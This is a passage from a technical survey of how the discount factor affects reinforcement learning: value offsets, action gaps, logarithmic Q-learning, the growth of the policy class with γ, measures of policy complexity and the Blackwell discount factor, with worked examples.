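The values grow about sixteenfold while the difference between A and B hardly changes. Multiplying everything by $1-\gamma$ would keep the values at a constant size, but it would shrink the differences. A network whose estimates can be wrong by 5 per cent would still rank A above B at γ = 0.8, but it could reverse them at γ = 0.99. The difficulty is therefore a large offset that all states share, which the agent can remove by subtracting the average reward from every reward.

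Naik and colleagues tested this with Q-learning, which updates Q-values from experience, on a task where the agent admits jobs to a set of servers. Without the subtraction, typical learned values rose from about 5 at γ = 0.5 to 1,434 at γ = 0.999, and performance got worse near γ = 1. With it, the values stayed below 1 and performance did not degrade at any discount factor tested. Two control tasks, one with linear features and one with a neural network, showed the same pattern. Much of Q-learning's trouble with long horizons in these tasks therefore came from the offset.

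*Reward Centering* covers only tasks that never end. In a task that ends, there is no long-run average, and subtracting a constant from every reward can change which policy is best. The offset can also help distinguish between states if the agent can get stuck in different parts of a task. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) allows for this by writing the expansion with a separate average reward for each state. If one door leads permanently to a machine that gives a reward of 1 per step and another to a machine that gives 2, the difference in value between the doors grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$. *Revisiting Value Iteration* (2025) excludes such cases by assuming that the agent always ends up in the same set of recurring states. Under that assumption, it defines a modified value function that remains finite at γ = 1.

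### Action gaps shrink at both extremes

What an agent needs from its values is the right order of actions, so the action gap matters more than the size of the values. Lehnert and colleagues' second result limits how large the gap can be. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, in at most $D$ steps on average if it takes the best route. After a bad action, the agent can then go to the best state and carry on from there, so the mistake costs only the delay. The difference between the best and the worst action in any state is therefore at most

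$$(1-\gamma^{D+1})\,V_{\max}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the highest value of any state. If rewards keep coming forever, $V_{\max}$ can grow as fast as $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the bound approaches $(D+1)R_{\max}$. But if the total reward is limited, the bound goes to 0 as γ approaches 1, because a delay then costs almost nothing.

A second bound covers a region that the agent eventually leaves. Suppose $D = 10$ within the region, the agent leaves after ten steps on average, no reward exceeds 1, and there are no rewards outside it. The largest possible gap is 2.0 at γ = 0.5, 4.5 at γ = 0.9, 1.0 at γ = 0.99 and 0.1 at γ = 0.999. In simulations with 100 random processes, Lehnert and colleagues found that the largest gap often rose and then fell in this way. The exception was a region next to the reward whose exits led only towards it, where the gap kept growing with γ.

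If the agent can't undo a mistake, however, the action gap can keep growing as γ approaches 1. This happens with the delivery robot from the first section, which can't return to the fork.

A long corridor with a single reward of 1 at one end shows what happens at both extremes. If the agent walks straight to the reward and receives it after a delay of $n$ steps, it gets $\gamma^n$. A step in the wrong direction adds two steps, so the action gap is $\gamma^n - \gamma^{n+2} = \gamma^n(1-\gamma^2)$:

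| γ | Gap at n = 1 | Gap at n = 10 | Gap at n = 40 | Largest gap ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.0007 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.9 | 0.171 | 0.066 | 0.0028 | 61 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.013 | 1.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0019 | 1.04 |

At γ = 0.999 the gaps are all small but about the same size. At γ = 0.5 the gap next to the reward is large and the one forty steps away is practically zero. The gap at delay $n$ is largest when $\gamma = \sqrt{n/(n+2)}$, which is 0.58 for one step, 0.91 for ten and 0.98 for forty. For the two longer delays, the corresponding mean horizon is close to the delay.

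### Fitting the true values of a fruit-collecting task

Lehnert and colleagues also tested how well neural networks can fit optimal values without trial-and-error learning. In their task, an agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid and got a reward of 1 for each fruit it reached. They computed the optimal values of all 1,386,375 states at a range of discount factors and trained networks of two sizes to reproduce them. The small network had one hidden layer of 50 units, and the large one had two, with 100 and 50 units. They then tested the agent using each network's predictions, always moving it to the neighbouring cell with the highest predicted value.

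Both networks did worst at low and at high discount factors. The small network deteriorated quickly from about γ = 0.8, while the large one did well over a much wider range. Longer training and different learning rates didn't help much.

Lehnert and colleagues attribute the failures at low γ to values that fall off too quickly away from the fruit for a network to resolve, and the failures at high γ to collapsing action gaps. They also read the small network's early decline as support for their complexity theorem. This is doubtful because the total reward in this task can never exceed the number of fruits, so the values don't grow in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the cube's increasing size can't explain the decline. Shrinking action gaps can explain it, because near γ = 1 the value of a state is close to the number of fruits left, wherever the agent stands, and the network has to detect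 small differences on top of that count.

The networks were trained on the correct values, so errors in estimating returns can't explain the poor fit. But the experiment doesn't show that the networks were unable to represent those values. As the paper acknowledges, training may have stopped at a poor solution.

### The 50-state chain

van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, examined the low end of the range more closely. Their task is a row of 50 states with an exit at each end. The left exit gives a positive reward, the right exit a negative one, and nothing else pays. The agent chooses left or right but sometimes slips the other way. "Always left" is optimal at every discount factor, so any failure must come from the way the agent learns its values.

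The agent estimated values as a weighted sum of features that each covered 1, 2, 3 or 5 neighbouring states. Features of width 1 amount to a plain table with a separate entry for every state. Wider features make neighbouring states share weights, but van Seijen and colleagues arranged them so that the agent could still represent every value function exactly. They updated the values for all states and actions about 110,000 times and checked whether the agent chose left in every state.

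The agent succeeded at every discount factor with a table, but with wider features it failed when γ was below a threshold that rose with the width of the features. The features could represent the correct values exactly, so the failure came from fitting the values.

Van Seijen and colleagues first tested two simple explanations for why low discount factors fail. If action gaps are too small, multiplying all rewards by 100 should help, since it makes every gap 100 times larger. If the gaps are too small *relative to the values*, adding 100 to every value should make performance worse. Neither change made a significant difference.

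The first result makes sense for a linear method that starts from zero, because larger rewards multiply all estimates, including their errors, by the same factor and leave the agent's choices unchanged. The paper notes that reward scale can matter a great deal for deep networks. The second result seems to conflict with the job-admission experiments, in which Naik and colleagues found that adding a constant to every reward changed how fast Q-learning learned. One likely reason for the difference is that their agent learned from random experience, whereas the chain experiment updated every state in each sweep.

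Van Seijen and colleagues' proposed explanation is that action gaps differ too much in size from state to state. They measure this variation as the standard deviation, across states, of the base-10 logarithm of the non-zero gaps. In the chain, it rises as γ falls. The corridor table shows why this could matter. At γ = 0.5, an error of 0.001 is harmless in the state next to the reward but a billion times too large forty steps away. Standard training methods minimise the average squared error, which may push errors towards a similar size in every state. They suggest this mechanism but say that it needs further tests.

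Their remedy, logarithmic Q-learning, stores the logarithm of each value. In the corridor, the values of the two actions are $\gamma^n$ and $\gamma^{n+2}$, and their logarithms differ by $2\ln(1/\gamma)$ at every distance. All gaps are then equal, and the order of the actions stays the same. Three additions make this work in general:

- A small constant, $\gamma^k$, keeps the logarithm finite at zero. It also means that the method can't accurately represent rewards more than about $k$ steps away.
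- If outcomes are random, the average of the logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average. The method therefore does part of its averaging on ordinary values before it takes logarithms.
- Logarithms of negative numbers don't exist, so the agent learns separate values for positive and negative rewards and subtracts one from the other.

On the chain, this removed the failures at low discount factors for every feature width. Changing the absolute size of the gaps had not done so, which is good evidence for the proposed explanation that their relative sizes matter. The explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because the agent succeeded even though the gaps in the values for negative rewards remained unequal. Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that avoiding a penalty rarely requires looking far ahead.

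They also added the method to DQN, a deep Q-learning algorithm, and called the result LogDQN. Of the discount factors they compared on six Atari games, LogDQN did best at γ = 0.96 (a mean horizon of 25 steps) and ordinary DQN at γ = 0.99 (100 steps). They did this tuning with an earlier version of LogDQN that lacked the correction for random outcomes. Much lower discount factors, such as 0.1 and 0.5, brought no improvement, possibly because the other settings no longer suited them.

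Logarithms also compress large values, which hurts in games with frequent rewards. Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Skiing, which has a reward on every step. They used a logarithm for small values and a linear function for large ones. Across 55 games, this combination improved on whichever of DQN and LogDQN did worse in each game and was competitive with the better one.

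The two explanations largely apply to different ranges of γ. The collapsing gaps that Lehnert and colleagues describe can explain failures near γ = 1 in tasks with a limited total reward. At low γ they too attribute failures to a lack of precision, but the chain experiment suggests that unequal gaps matter more there than small ones. The chain also shows that values can be hard to learn even when the policy is as simple as possible ("always left"). *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) measures the complexity of the value function separately from that of the policy.

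### Reaching distant goals

More recent work has found the same problem in larger tasks, where simulated robots learn to reach goals from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that when goals are far away, learned values often rank states in the wrong order. Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the difference between two states depends on distance. The agent pays 1 for every step until it reaches the goal. If it is $d$ steps away, a state that is Δ steps closer is better by

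$$\gamma^{d-\Delta}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{\Delta}}{1-\gamma}$$

As γ approaches 1, this difference approaches Δ, so it doesn't vanish as it does in the corridor. A delay still lowers the return because the agent is penalized at each step instead of rewarded once at the goal. At any fixed γ below 1, however, the difference shrinks exponentially with distance from the goal. At γ = 0.99, being 25 steps closer raises the value by 17 if the goal is 50 steps away but by only 0.001 if it is 1,000 steps away.

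One remedy is to treat $k$ steps as one long step, discounted once, which replaces $d$ and $\Delta$ in the formula with $d/k$ and $\Delta/k$. With $k = 10$, the difference rises from 0.001 to 0.93 for the distant goal but falls from 17 to 2.4 for the nearby goal, and states within the same ten-step block become hard to tell apart. Dutenhefner and colleagues show that the best $k$ grows in proportion to the distance, and that this $k$ makes the number of long steps to the goal roughly equal to the mean horizon, much as in the corridor.

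Their measurements agree. In every environment they tested, the $k$ that gave the most reliable ranking of states increased with distance. They therefore trained a single value function that takes $k$ as an input and used several values of $k$ at once to train the policy. On a standard set of benchmark tasks, this raised the average success rate by 7 percentage points over the best method with a fixed $k$.

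Long horizons cause a different problem when an agent learns values from its own estimates. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) reports that standard algorithms failed on the hardest robot tasks even with up to a billion recorded steps and, in some runs, networks with 591 million parameters. Park and colleagues argue that each update copies errors from the estimate for the next state, so errors build up over a long chain of updates.

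To isolate this effect, they used a combination lock, a row of states in which one wrong action sends the agent back to the start. They compared a learner that updates each state from the next one with a learner that updates it from the state 64 steps later. As they lengthened the lock from 256 to 4,096 states, the one-step learner's performance fell faster. Neither learner discounted and both had the same correct values to find, so the difference came from the number of updates in the chain. However, Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* that longer updates follow the recorded behaviour, so if that behaviour was poor, the values reflect its mistakes. Their method balances short and long updates automatically. On long tasks, it outperformed earlier ways of shortening the horizon.

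Some guarantees also require a limited horizon. *Continuous-time reinforcement learning* (2026) proves that a method's value estimates come within a constant factor of the best possible approximation, but only if the agent discounts the future at or above a minimum rate.

Lowering the discount factor makes each state's value depend more on nearby rewards and limits how far errors spread between states. But it also shrinks the differences in value between states far from any reward, and a learned value function may not be accurate enough to rank actions there.

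## What a shorter horizon does to the set of possible policies

The third link of the argument, from values to policies, relies mainly on a theorem by Jiang and colleagues. They proved that as γ rises, the set of policies that could be optimal never loses a member and can grow from a single policy to a large share of all policies.

### The theorem

Fix the states, the actions and the rewards, and let the transitions be anything. The policy class at discount factor γ contains every policy that is optimal for at least one choice of transitions:

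$$\Pi_{R,\gamma} = \{\pi : \text{there is a } T \text{ for which } \pi \text{ is optimal in } \langle S, A, T, R, \gamma\rangle\}$$

Theorem 1 of Jiang and colleagues makes three claims about this class:

- At γ = 0 it has one member, $|\Pi_{R,0}| = 1$, if no state has two actions tied for the highest reward.
- It never loses a member as γ rises. If $\gamma \le \gamma' < 1$, then $\Pi_{R,\gamma} \subseteq \Pi_{R,\gamma'}$.
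- At some γ below 1 it has at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ members, if the best reward available in one state is higher than the best available in another.

When γ = 0, the agent gives future rewards no weight, so it takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The transitions don't affect which action that is.

### Slowing the world down

To prove that the class never loses a member, Jiang and colleagues take a policy that is optimal at γ and construct a world in which it is also optimal at the higher discount factor γ′. The new world is a slowed-down copy of the old one. On each step it stands still with probability α, and otherwise it moves as before:

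$$T'(s,a,s') = (1-\alpha)\,T(s,a,s') + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[s = s'], \qquad \alpha = \frac{1-\gamma/\gamma'}{1-\gamma}$$

With this α, each policy's value in the slow world at γ′ is its value in the old world at γ, multiplied by $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma')$. The multiplier is the same for all policies, so the best policy in the old world is also the best in the slow world.

For γ = 0.5 and γ′ = 0.9, α is 8/9 and the multiplier is 5. In a simpler version of the delivery robot's task, the door always opens on the first push and the parcel behind it is worth 1.5. Going left still earns 1 immediately.

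| World | γ | Value of left | Value of right | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | left |
| Original | 0.9 | 1 | 1.35 | right |
| Stands still with probability 8/9 | 0.9 | 5 | 3.75 | left |

In the slow world, a robot that goes left collects 1 on every step until the world moves. Each further step is discounted by another factor of 0.9 and happens with probability 8/9, so the expected total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, or 5. A robot that goes right collects nothing until the world moves, and by then discounting has halved the value of what follows, on average. The door is worth 1.5 × 5 = 7.5, so going right is worth only 3.75. The robot with γ = 0.9 therefore goes left, as a robot with γ = 0.5 does in the original world.

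Whether a horizon is long or short depends on how often the state changes. If discounting is read as a chance of stopping at each step, an agent with γ = 0.9 expects nine more transitions before the task ends. If each transition leaves the state unchanged with probability 8/9, only one of those nine changes it on average, and an agent with γ = 0.5 also expects one transition. Judging an agent's horizon therefore requires knowing how often a step changes the state, as well as γ and the length of a step. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* likewise finds that the loss from a short horizon depends on properties of the rewards and transitions, even when the planner's model is accurate.

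The construction doesn't generally work in reverse. Making an agent with γ = 0.5 act like one with γ = 0.9 would take α = −8, which isn't a probability. Any world can be slowed down, but speeding one up this much is possible only if, at every step, it already has at least an 8/9 chance of staying in its current state, whatever the agent does.

As γ rises, the *chosen* policy can change and then change back. In the fork from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* described earlier, the best branch changes from left to right and back to left. This is consistent with the theorem, because a policy that stops being optimal in one world is still optimal in some other world and so stays in the class.

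### How large the class becomes

The proof of the lower bound is also a construction. Let $s^*$ be the state with the highest reward, earned by action $a^*$, and let $s'$ be a state whose best action, $a'$, earns less. Choose any policy that takes $a^*$ in $s^*$ and $a'$ in $s'$, with any actions elsewhere. Then build an environment where the agent can never leave $s'$, and where, in every other state, the policy's action leads to $s^*$ and all other actions lead to $s'$. The agent can therefore stay in $s^*$ forever by repeating $a^*$.

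In any third state $s$, the policy's action has value $R(s,\pi(s)) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}R(s^*,a^*)$, while any other action $a$ has value $R(s,a) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}R(s',a')$. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the better destination outweighs any difference in immediate reward. The construction fixes the policy in only two states, which leaves $|A|^{|S|-2}$ policies.

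With 10 states and 2 actions there are $2^{10}$ = 1,024 policies. The class contains 1 of them at γ = 0 and at least $2^8$ = 256 near γ = 1. Jiang and colleagues describe the lower bound as "almost all" of the possible policies, but the guaranteed fraction is $1/|A|^2$, which is a quarter here and 1 per cent with ten actions. The description fits better on a logarithmic scale, where 256 policies are 8 bits out of 10, and 100 states would give 98 bits out of 100.

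The true number can be much higher than the guarantee. Suppose there are two states with two actions each, and the rewards are 0.6 and 0.5 in the first state and 0.2 and 0.1 in the second. The theorem guarantees only one policy, but at γ = 0.5 each of the four possible policies can be optimal. Even taking the lower reward in both states is optimal if those actions lead to the first state and the others lead to the second.

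How close γ must be to 1 depends on the rewards. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best rewards in $s^*$ and $s'$ differ by $D$, the construction works for all $|A|^{|S|-2}$ policies once γ exceeds $1/(1+D)$. For $D = 0.01$, this threshold is about 0.99. But random rewards for 10 states and 2 actions give an average $D$ of about 0.68, and at that value all 256 policies are possible once γ exceeds about 0.6.

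A low discount factor rules out policies that give up too much immediate reward. No two states can differ in value by more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so an action can be optimal only if its immediate reward is within $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of the highest available in that state. This limit is 0.11 at γ = 0.1, 0.43 at γ = 0.3 and 1 at γ = 0.5, where it no longer excludes anything. With random rewards and γ = 0.1, about two of the ten states have a second action within the limit, so the class contains at most about four policies. Over all possible dynamics, most of the reduction can therefore come at discount factors that few designers would want to use, and lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 may remove hardly any policies.

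The theorem does not specify how the class grows between the two ends. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* estimated the growth by simulation. For a fixed reward function with 10 states and 2 actions, the researchers generated random transitions, computed the optimal policy for each, and continued until 5,000 draws in a row produced no new policy. The number of policies grew gradually with γ, roughly as $11e^\gamma - 10$. This formula gives about 8 policies at γ = 0.5, 17 at 0.9 and 20 at 0.99.

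Twenty is far below the guaranteed 256. One reason may be that each action in these random worlds led to five of the ten states, so the agent soon ended up in similar states whatever it did. Jiang and colleagues' proof uses deterministic worlds, which this sampling method never generates. The researchers also ran only ten sweeps of value iteration, which leaves out 90 per cent of the discount weight at γ = 0.99 and could have missed some policies. Still, the simulation suggests that the class is much smaller when the dynamics are typical of some known kind than when they are unrestricted.

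### Unknown rewards and the Rademacher measure

The theorem requires the rewards to be fixed and known. If they could vary as well, any policy could be made optimal at any discount factor by giving a reward of 1 for the policy's own actions and 0 for all others. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) uses the same class for agents that learn a series of related tasks, and also assumes known rewards.

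To cover rewards that the agent has to estimate, Jiang and colleagues turned to Rademacher complexity, the measure of how well a set can match random noise that Lehnert and colleagues applied to value functions. Here the set contains one function for each policy π, including policies that could never be optimal. The function takes a sampled reward $r$ and next state $s'$ and returns

$$f^\pi(r, s') = r + \gamma V^\pi(s')$$

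For every state and action, they calculated how well the best of these functions could match random signs on the agent's samples, and took the highest result. At γ = 0 all the functions are identical, because each returns $r$, so the complexity is 0. As γ rises, the policies' values differ more, so it becomes easier to find a function that happens to fit the noise.

The measure, averaged over 10,000 random problems, rose with γ for every sample size they tried, from 2 to 20 samples per state and action. They did not prove that it always rises, leaving that to future work. As with Lehnert and colleagues' result, part of the increase comes from larger values rather than a greater variety of policies. That is appropriate for bounding errors in value, but it makes the measure a poor guide to how many different behaviours are possible.

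### The same theorem for inferred rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain an expert's behaviour. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) give a parallel theorem in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the transitions are fixed and the rewards vary. They claim that the policy class contains one policy at γ = 0, never loses a policy as γ rises, and reaches at least $(|A|-1)^{|S|-1}|S|$ policies near γ = 1 under mild conditions.

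The proof that the class never shrinks changes the rewards rather than slowing the transitions. To go from γ to γ′, it multiplies each state's old value by $1 - \gamma/\gamma'$ and subtracts the result from every reward in that state. In the simplified robot task, going from 0.5 to 0.9 makes this factor four ninths. The fork's old value is 1, so the rewards there become 0.56 for left and −0.44 for right. The reward for the parcel behind the door drops from 1.5 to 0.83. At γ = 0.9, right is now worth −0.44 + 0.9 × 0.83, or 0.31, so left is still better by 0.25, as before.

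The claim about γ = 0 holds if the best immediate action in each state is the same for all the reward functions considered. This condition is stricter than the one in the paper's definition. Xu and colleagues require each reward function to have a single best immediate action in every state, but they let that action differ between reward functions. Any policy can then be optimal at γ = 0, so the class already contains every policy. The step from γ to γ′ preserves the stricter condition because it lowers all rewards in a state equally.

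The lower bound also falls short of nearly all possible policies, which is how the paper describes it. With 10 states, it guarantees 10 of the 1,024 policies when there are 2 actions and about 19 per cent of policies when there are 4. The proof also covers only one kind of world, where the best immediate action keeps the agent in place and every other action sends it to a random other state. In a world where actions don't affect what happens next, the class with fixed best actions contains only one policy at every discount factor.

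Xu and colleagues tested two inverse reinforcement learning algorithms on four grid tasks with a true discount factor of 0.99, and counted the states where the learned policy differed from the expert's. A discount factor below 0.99 gave the fewest errors at every amount of expert data, but the best value fell and then rose as the data increased. They suggest that when data are very scarce, a long horizon helps the algorithm extend what it has seen to nearby states. These results agree with the idea that short horizons reduce overfitting, but Xu and colleagues didn't count policies, so the results don't test the theorem directly.

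### What the count means for someone inspecting a policy

Later papers often cite the theorem in a shortened form. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026), for example, describes the effective horizon as "known to control the complexity of the policy class". This is correct if complexity means the number of candidate policies, which is different from the complexity of the single policy an inspector usually has to read.

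Suppose an agent has 1,000 states, and the action with the highest immediate reward is sometimes left and sometimes right, with no pattern. At γ = 0 the class of possible policies has one member, but writing that policy down without referring to the rewards takes a table of about 1,000 entries. At a high γ the class is enormous and can include "always left", which is as short as a policy can be. Shrinking the class can therefore remove simple policies and leave only a complicated one. Park and colleagues suggest that the mapping from states to optimal actions can become more complex as the horizon grows, for instance when goals are far away, but that claim is about individual policies, and Theorem 1 doesn't establish it.

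Policies can be counted similarly in imitation learning, where a student learns to copy a teacher's actions. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) counts two policies as one if they act alike on everything the student sees within the first $H$ steps. A larger $H$ can only split policies that were counted as one, so the count never falls. The paper attributes the increase to more varied decision histories and notes that the student's model gains no parameters.

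The count also covers all possible dynamics. For any given transitions, rewards and γ, there is only one optimal policy if no actions tie, so the size of the class is irrelevant to an inspector who knows all three.

A smaller class of possible policies helps an inspector who doesn't know what model of the world the agent has learned. An agent that plans exactly follows a policy that is optimal for its own model, however wrong that model is. If the inspector knows the rewards and the planning discount, the policy must be in the class. The smaller the class, the less information the inspector needs to identify the policy. Picking one policy out of 256 takes at least eight yes-or-no answers in the worst case, such as whether the agent goes left in a given state. At γ = 0 the inspector needs no answers, because only one policy is possible. (The logarithm of the count also appears in Jiang and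 colleagues' bound on planning loss.) In the simulation, identifying the policy takes an estimated 4.3 or so bits of information at γ = 0.99, 4.1 at γ = 0.9 and 3.0 at γ = 0.5, so a moderate reduction in γ makes little difference.

At very low discount factors, the inspector can also rule out particular actions. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.1, the agent never gives up more than 0.11 of immediate reward, whatever it believes about the consequences. This guarantee depends on exact planning, because errors in fitting the values, like those on the 50-state chain, can produce a policy that isn't optimal for any model of the world.

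## Whether a single policy becomes simpler

A shorter horizon can shrink the set of policies that could be optimal, but an inspector usually has to read one policy. Lowering γ can make that policy's description shorter or longer, or leave it unchanged, depending on the task.

A *longer* horizon can simplify a policy, as in a corridor of eight cells with a ninth at the right-hand end. On each step the agent moves one cell left or right, except that a left move in cell 1 leaves it where it is. Moving right gives a reward of 1 in cells 1, 4, 5, 7 and 8, moving left gives a reward of 1 in cells 2, 3 and 6, and all other moves give nothing. After reaching cell 9, the agent receives a reward of 5 on every step forever.

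At γ = 0 the agent makes whichever move gives an immediate reward, so its policy follows the irregular reward table: right, left, left, right, right, left, right, right. At γ = 0.9 the optimal policy is "always right". Cell 9 is then worth 50, and moving right is worth 46 from cell 8 and 24.9 from cell 1. In the three cells where the immediate reward is on the left, moving right is still worth more: 26.6 against 23.4 in cell 2, 29.5 against 24.9 in cell 3, and 38.2 against 32.8 in cell 6. In the other cells, moving right gives the larger immediate reward and leads to a better cell.

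### Four measures of policy complexity

A decision tree is a common way to write a policy. Each inner node tests a condition on the state, and each leaf gives an action. *1-2-3-Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes the usual construction. If the policy takes the same action in every state, the tree is a single leaf. Otherwise, a test splits the states, and the procedure repeats on each part. The policy "always right" therefore needs one leaf. With tests such as "is the cell number above 3?", the policy at γ = 0 needs five leaves, one for each unbroken run of cells with the same action.

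The size of the tree depends on which tests are allowed. If a test can check which move is rewarded, the policy at γ = 0 needs only two leaves. Finding the smallest tree is NP-complete, so practical methods rely on heuristics and may return a larger tree than necessary. A short horizon doesn't remove this difficulty. Computing an optimal tree-shaped policy is NP-hard even when the task lasts one step, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021).

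Another measure is the number of state features that affect the action. In the corridor, that number is one (the cell number) at γ = 0 and zero at γ = 0.9. But this measure does not reflect how the policy uses a feature, so a policy that switches action once along the corridor scores the same as one that switches in every cell.

Researchers often measure the complexity of a neural network policy by counting its linear regions. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. States that switch on the same units form a region, within which the network's output is a linear function of the state. More regions allow more complicated behaviour but don't require it, since a large network could have thousands of regions and still choose "right" in all of them.

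The last measure is the mutual information between state and action, which is how much knowing the state tells an observer about the action:

$$I(S;A) = \sum_{s,a} p(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\log_2 \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{p(a)}$$

Here $p(s)$ is how often the agent is in state $s$, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it then takes action $a$, and $p(a)$ is how often it takes $a$ overall. If all eight cells are equally likely, the corridor policy at γ = 0 scores 0.95 bits and "always right" scores 0. Mutual information does not depend on how the actions are arranged across the cells, so "right in cells 1 to 5, left in cells 6 to 8" also scores 0.95 bits, even though it needs only two leaves.

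Whether a policy becomes simpler also depends on where the agent goes. If the agent with γ = 0 starts in cell 1, it moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever. Someone who only needs to predict this agent can ignore the other six cells, although the full policy covers them.

### A lock that reverses the result

The combination lock that Park and colleagues used to study value learning suggests a task in which the policy for the longer horizon needs the longer description. In their version, each state has a randomly chosen correct action, and they point out that the agent has to memorise all of these actions to reach the goal. Without discounting, each state is worth one step less than the next, so the values follow a regular pattern even though the policy is a random string. In the 50-state chain, by contrast, the policy was trivial and the values were hard to learn.

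For comparison with the corridor, suppose the lock has eight cells and two buttons, A and B. The correct button moves the agent forward one cell, and the wrong one sends it back to cell 1. The code is A, B, B, A, A, B, A, A. Pressing A always gives a reward of 1, pressing B gives none, and cell 9 again gives 5 per step forever. At γ = 0 the best policy is "always A". At γ = 0.9 it is the full code, because following the code is worth 24.9 from cell 1 and more from every later cell, while a wrong press is worth at most 23.4.

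The two tasks switch policies at the same discount factors:

| γ | Corridor, cells 1–8 | Leaves | Lock, cells 1–8 | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | R L L R R L R R | 5 | A A A A A A A A | 1 |
| 0.50 to 0.69 | R L L R R R R R | 3 | A A A A A B A A | 3 |
| 0.69 to 0.75 | R L R R R R R R | 3 | A A B A A B A A | 5 |
| Above 0.75 | R R R R R R R R | 1 | A B B A A B A A | 5 |

In both tasks the agent can give up an immediate reward of 1 to get closer to cell 9. The corridor has irregular rewards but a simple route, and the lock is the opposite. Lowering γ makes the agent more short-sighted, so its policy follows the pattern of the rewards rather than the pattern of the routes to the best rewards. Whether this simplifies the policy depends largely on which pattern is simpler.

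### Why policies change in jumps

The policies in the table stay the same over a range of discount factors and then change in one cell. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) explain in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* why this happens in every task with finitely many states and actions. The Bellman equation for a fixed policy is a system of linear equations, so the policy's value in each state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values in a state is also such a ratio, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many discount factors. Because there are finitely many policies to compare, the set of optimal policies can change only finitely often, and so can the size of the smallest tree.

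A policy can also stop being optimal and then become optimal again as γ increases, as in the fork task from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*. The left branch gives an immediate reward of 10. The right branch gives rewards of 0, 50 and then −50, so its discounted return is $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$, which exceeds 10 only when γ is between 0.28 and 0.72. Lowering the planning discount from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore switches the agent from the left branch to the right, where it incurs the penalty, and the policy is exactly as simple as before.

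Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the optimal policy can alternate between two policies any number of times as the discount factor γ rises. In their construction, one action pays 1 and ends the task, and the other leads through a chain of states with rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, so its value is the polynomial $r_0 + r_1\gamma + r_2\gamma^2 + \dots$. They can choose the rewards so that this polynomial crosses 1 at any list of discount factors, for example 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If we add a separate state in which the first action is always best, the smallest tree for the optimal policy alternates between one leaf and two as γ rises, so there is no general rule that complexity only increases or only decreases with the horizon.

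### The Blackwell discount factor

The changes stop before γ reaches 1. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal at every discount factor sufficiently close to 1, and Blackwell (1962) proved that every finite Markov decision process has such a policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{bw}}$, as the lowest threshold above which the optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. It is about 0.75 in the corridor and the lock, 0.72 in the fork task, and 0.5 for the delivery robot.

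Above this threshold, a longer horizon doesn't make the optimal policy more complex. In the lock, raising γ from 0.8 to 0.999 multiplies the mean horizon by 200 but changes none of the eight actions, so lowering it back to 0.8 can't make the policy easier to read.

The Blackwell discount factor can be higher than the point from which a Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. In one of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, an action worth 1 is optimal at every discount factor from 0.5 upwards, but another action, worth $\frac{8}{3}\gamma - \frac{16}{9}\gamma^2$, ties with it at γ = 0.75. An algorithm run at 0.75 could return either action, so the Blackwell discount factor is 0.75.

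In practice, it is hard to know whether a given γ is above the threshold. Suppose one machine pays 1 per step and another, eight unpaid steps away, pays 1.01. The agent should move to the better machine only if γ exceeds 0.9988. Grand-Clément and Petrik give a bound that holds for every finite task with rational rewards and probabilities. Write these numbers with a common denominator $m$, let $r_\infty$ be the largest reward numerator in absolute value, and let $|S|$ be the number of states. Then

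$$\gamma_{\text{bw}} < 1 - \frac{1}{2N^{N/2+2}(L+1)^N}, \qquad N = 2|S|-1, \quad L = 2|S|\,r_\infty\, m^{2|S|}\,4^{|S|}$$

The proof uses the fact that γ = 1 is always a root of the polynomial that compares two policies, and that distinct roots of a polynomial with integer coefficients can't be arbitrarily close together. For the nine-state corridor, the bound shows only that the threshold is at least about $3 \times 10^{-139}$ below 1, while the true distance is 0.25. The bound is useful for proving that algorithms run in polynomial time, but it is too loose to help a designer choose γ.

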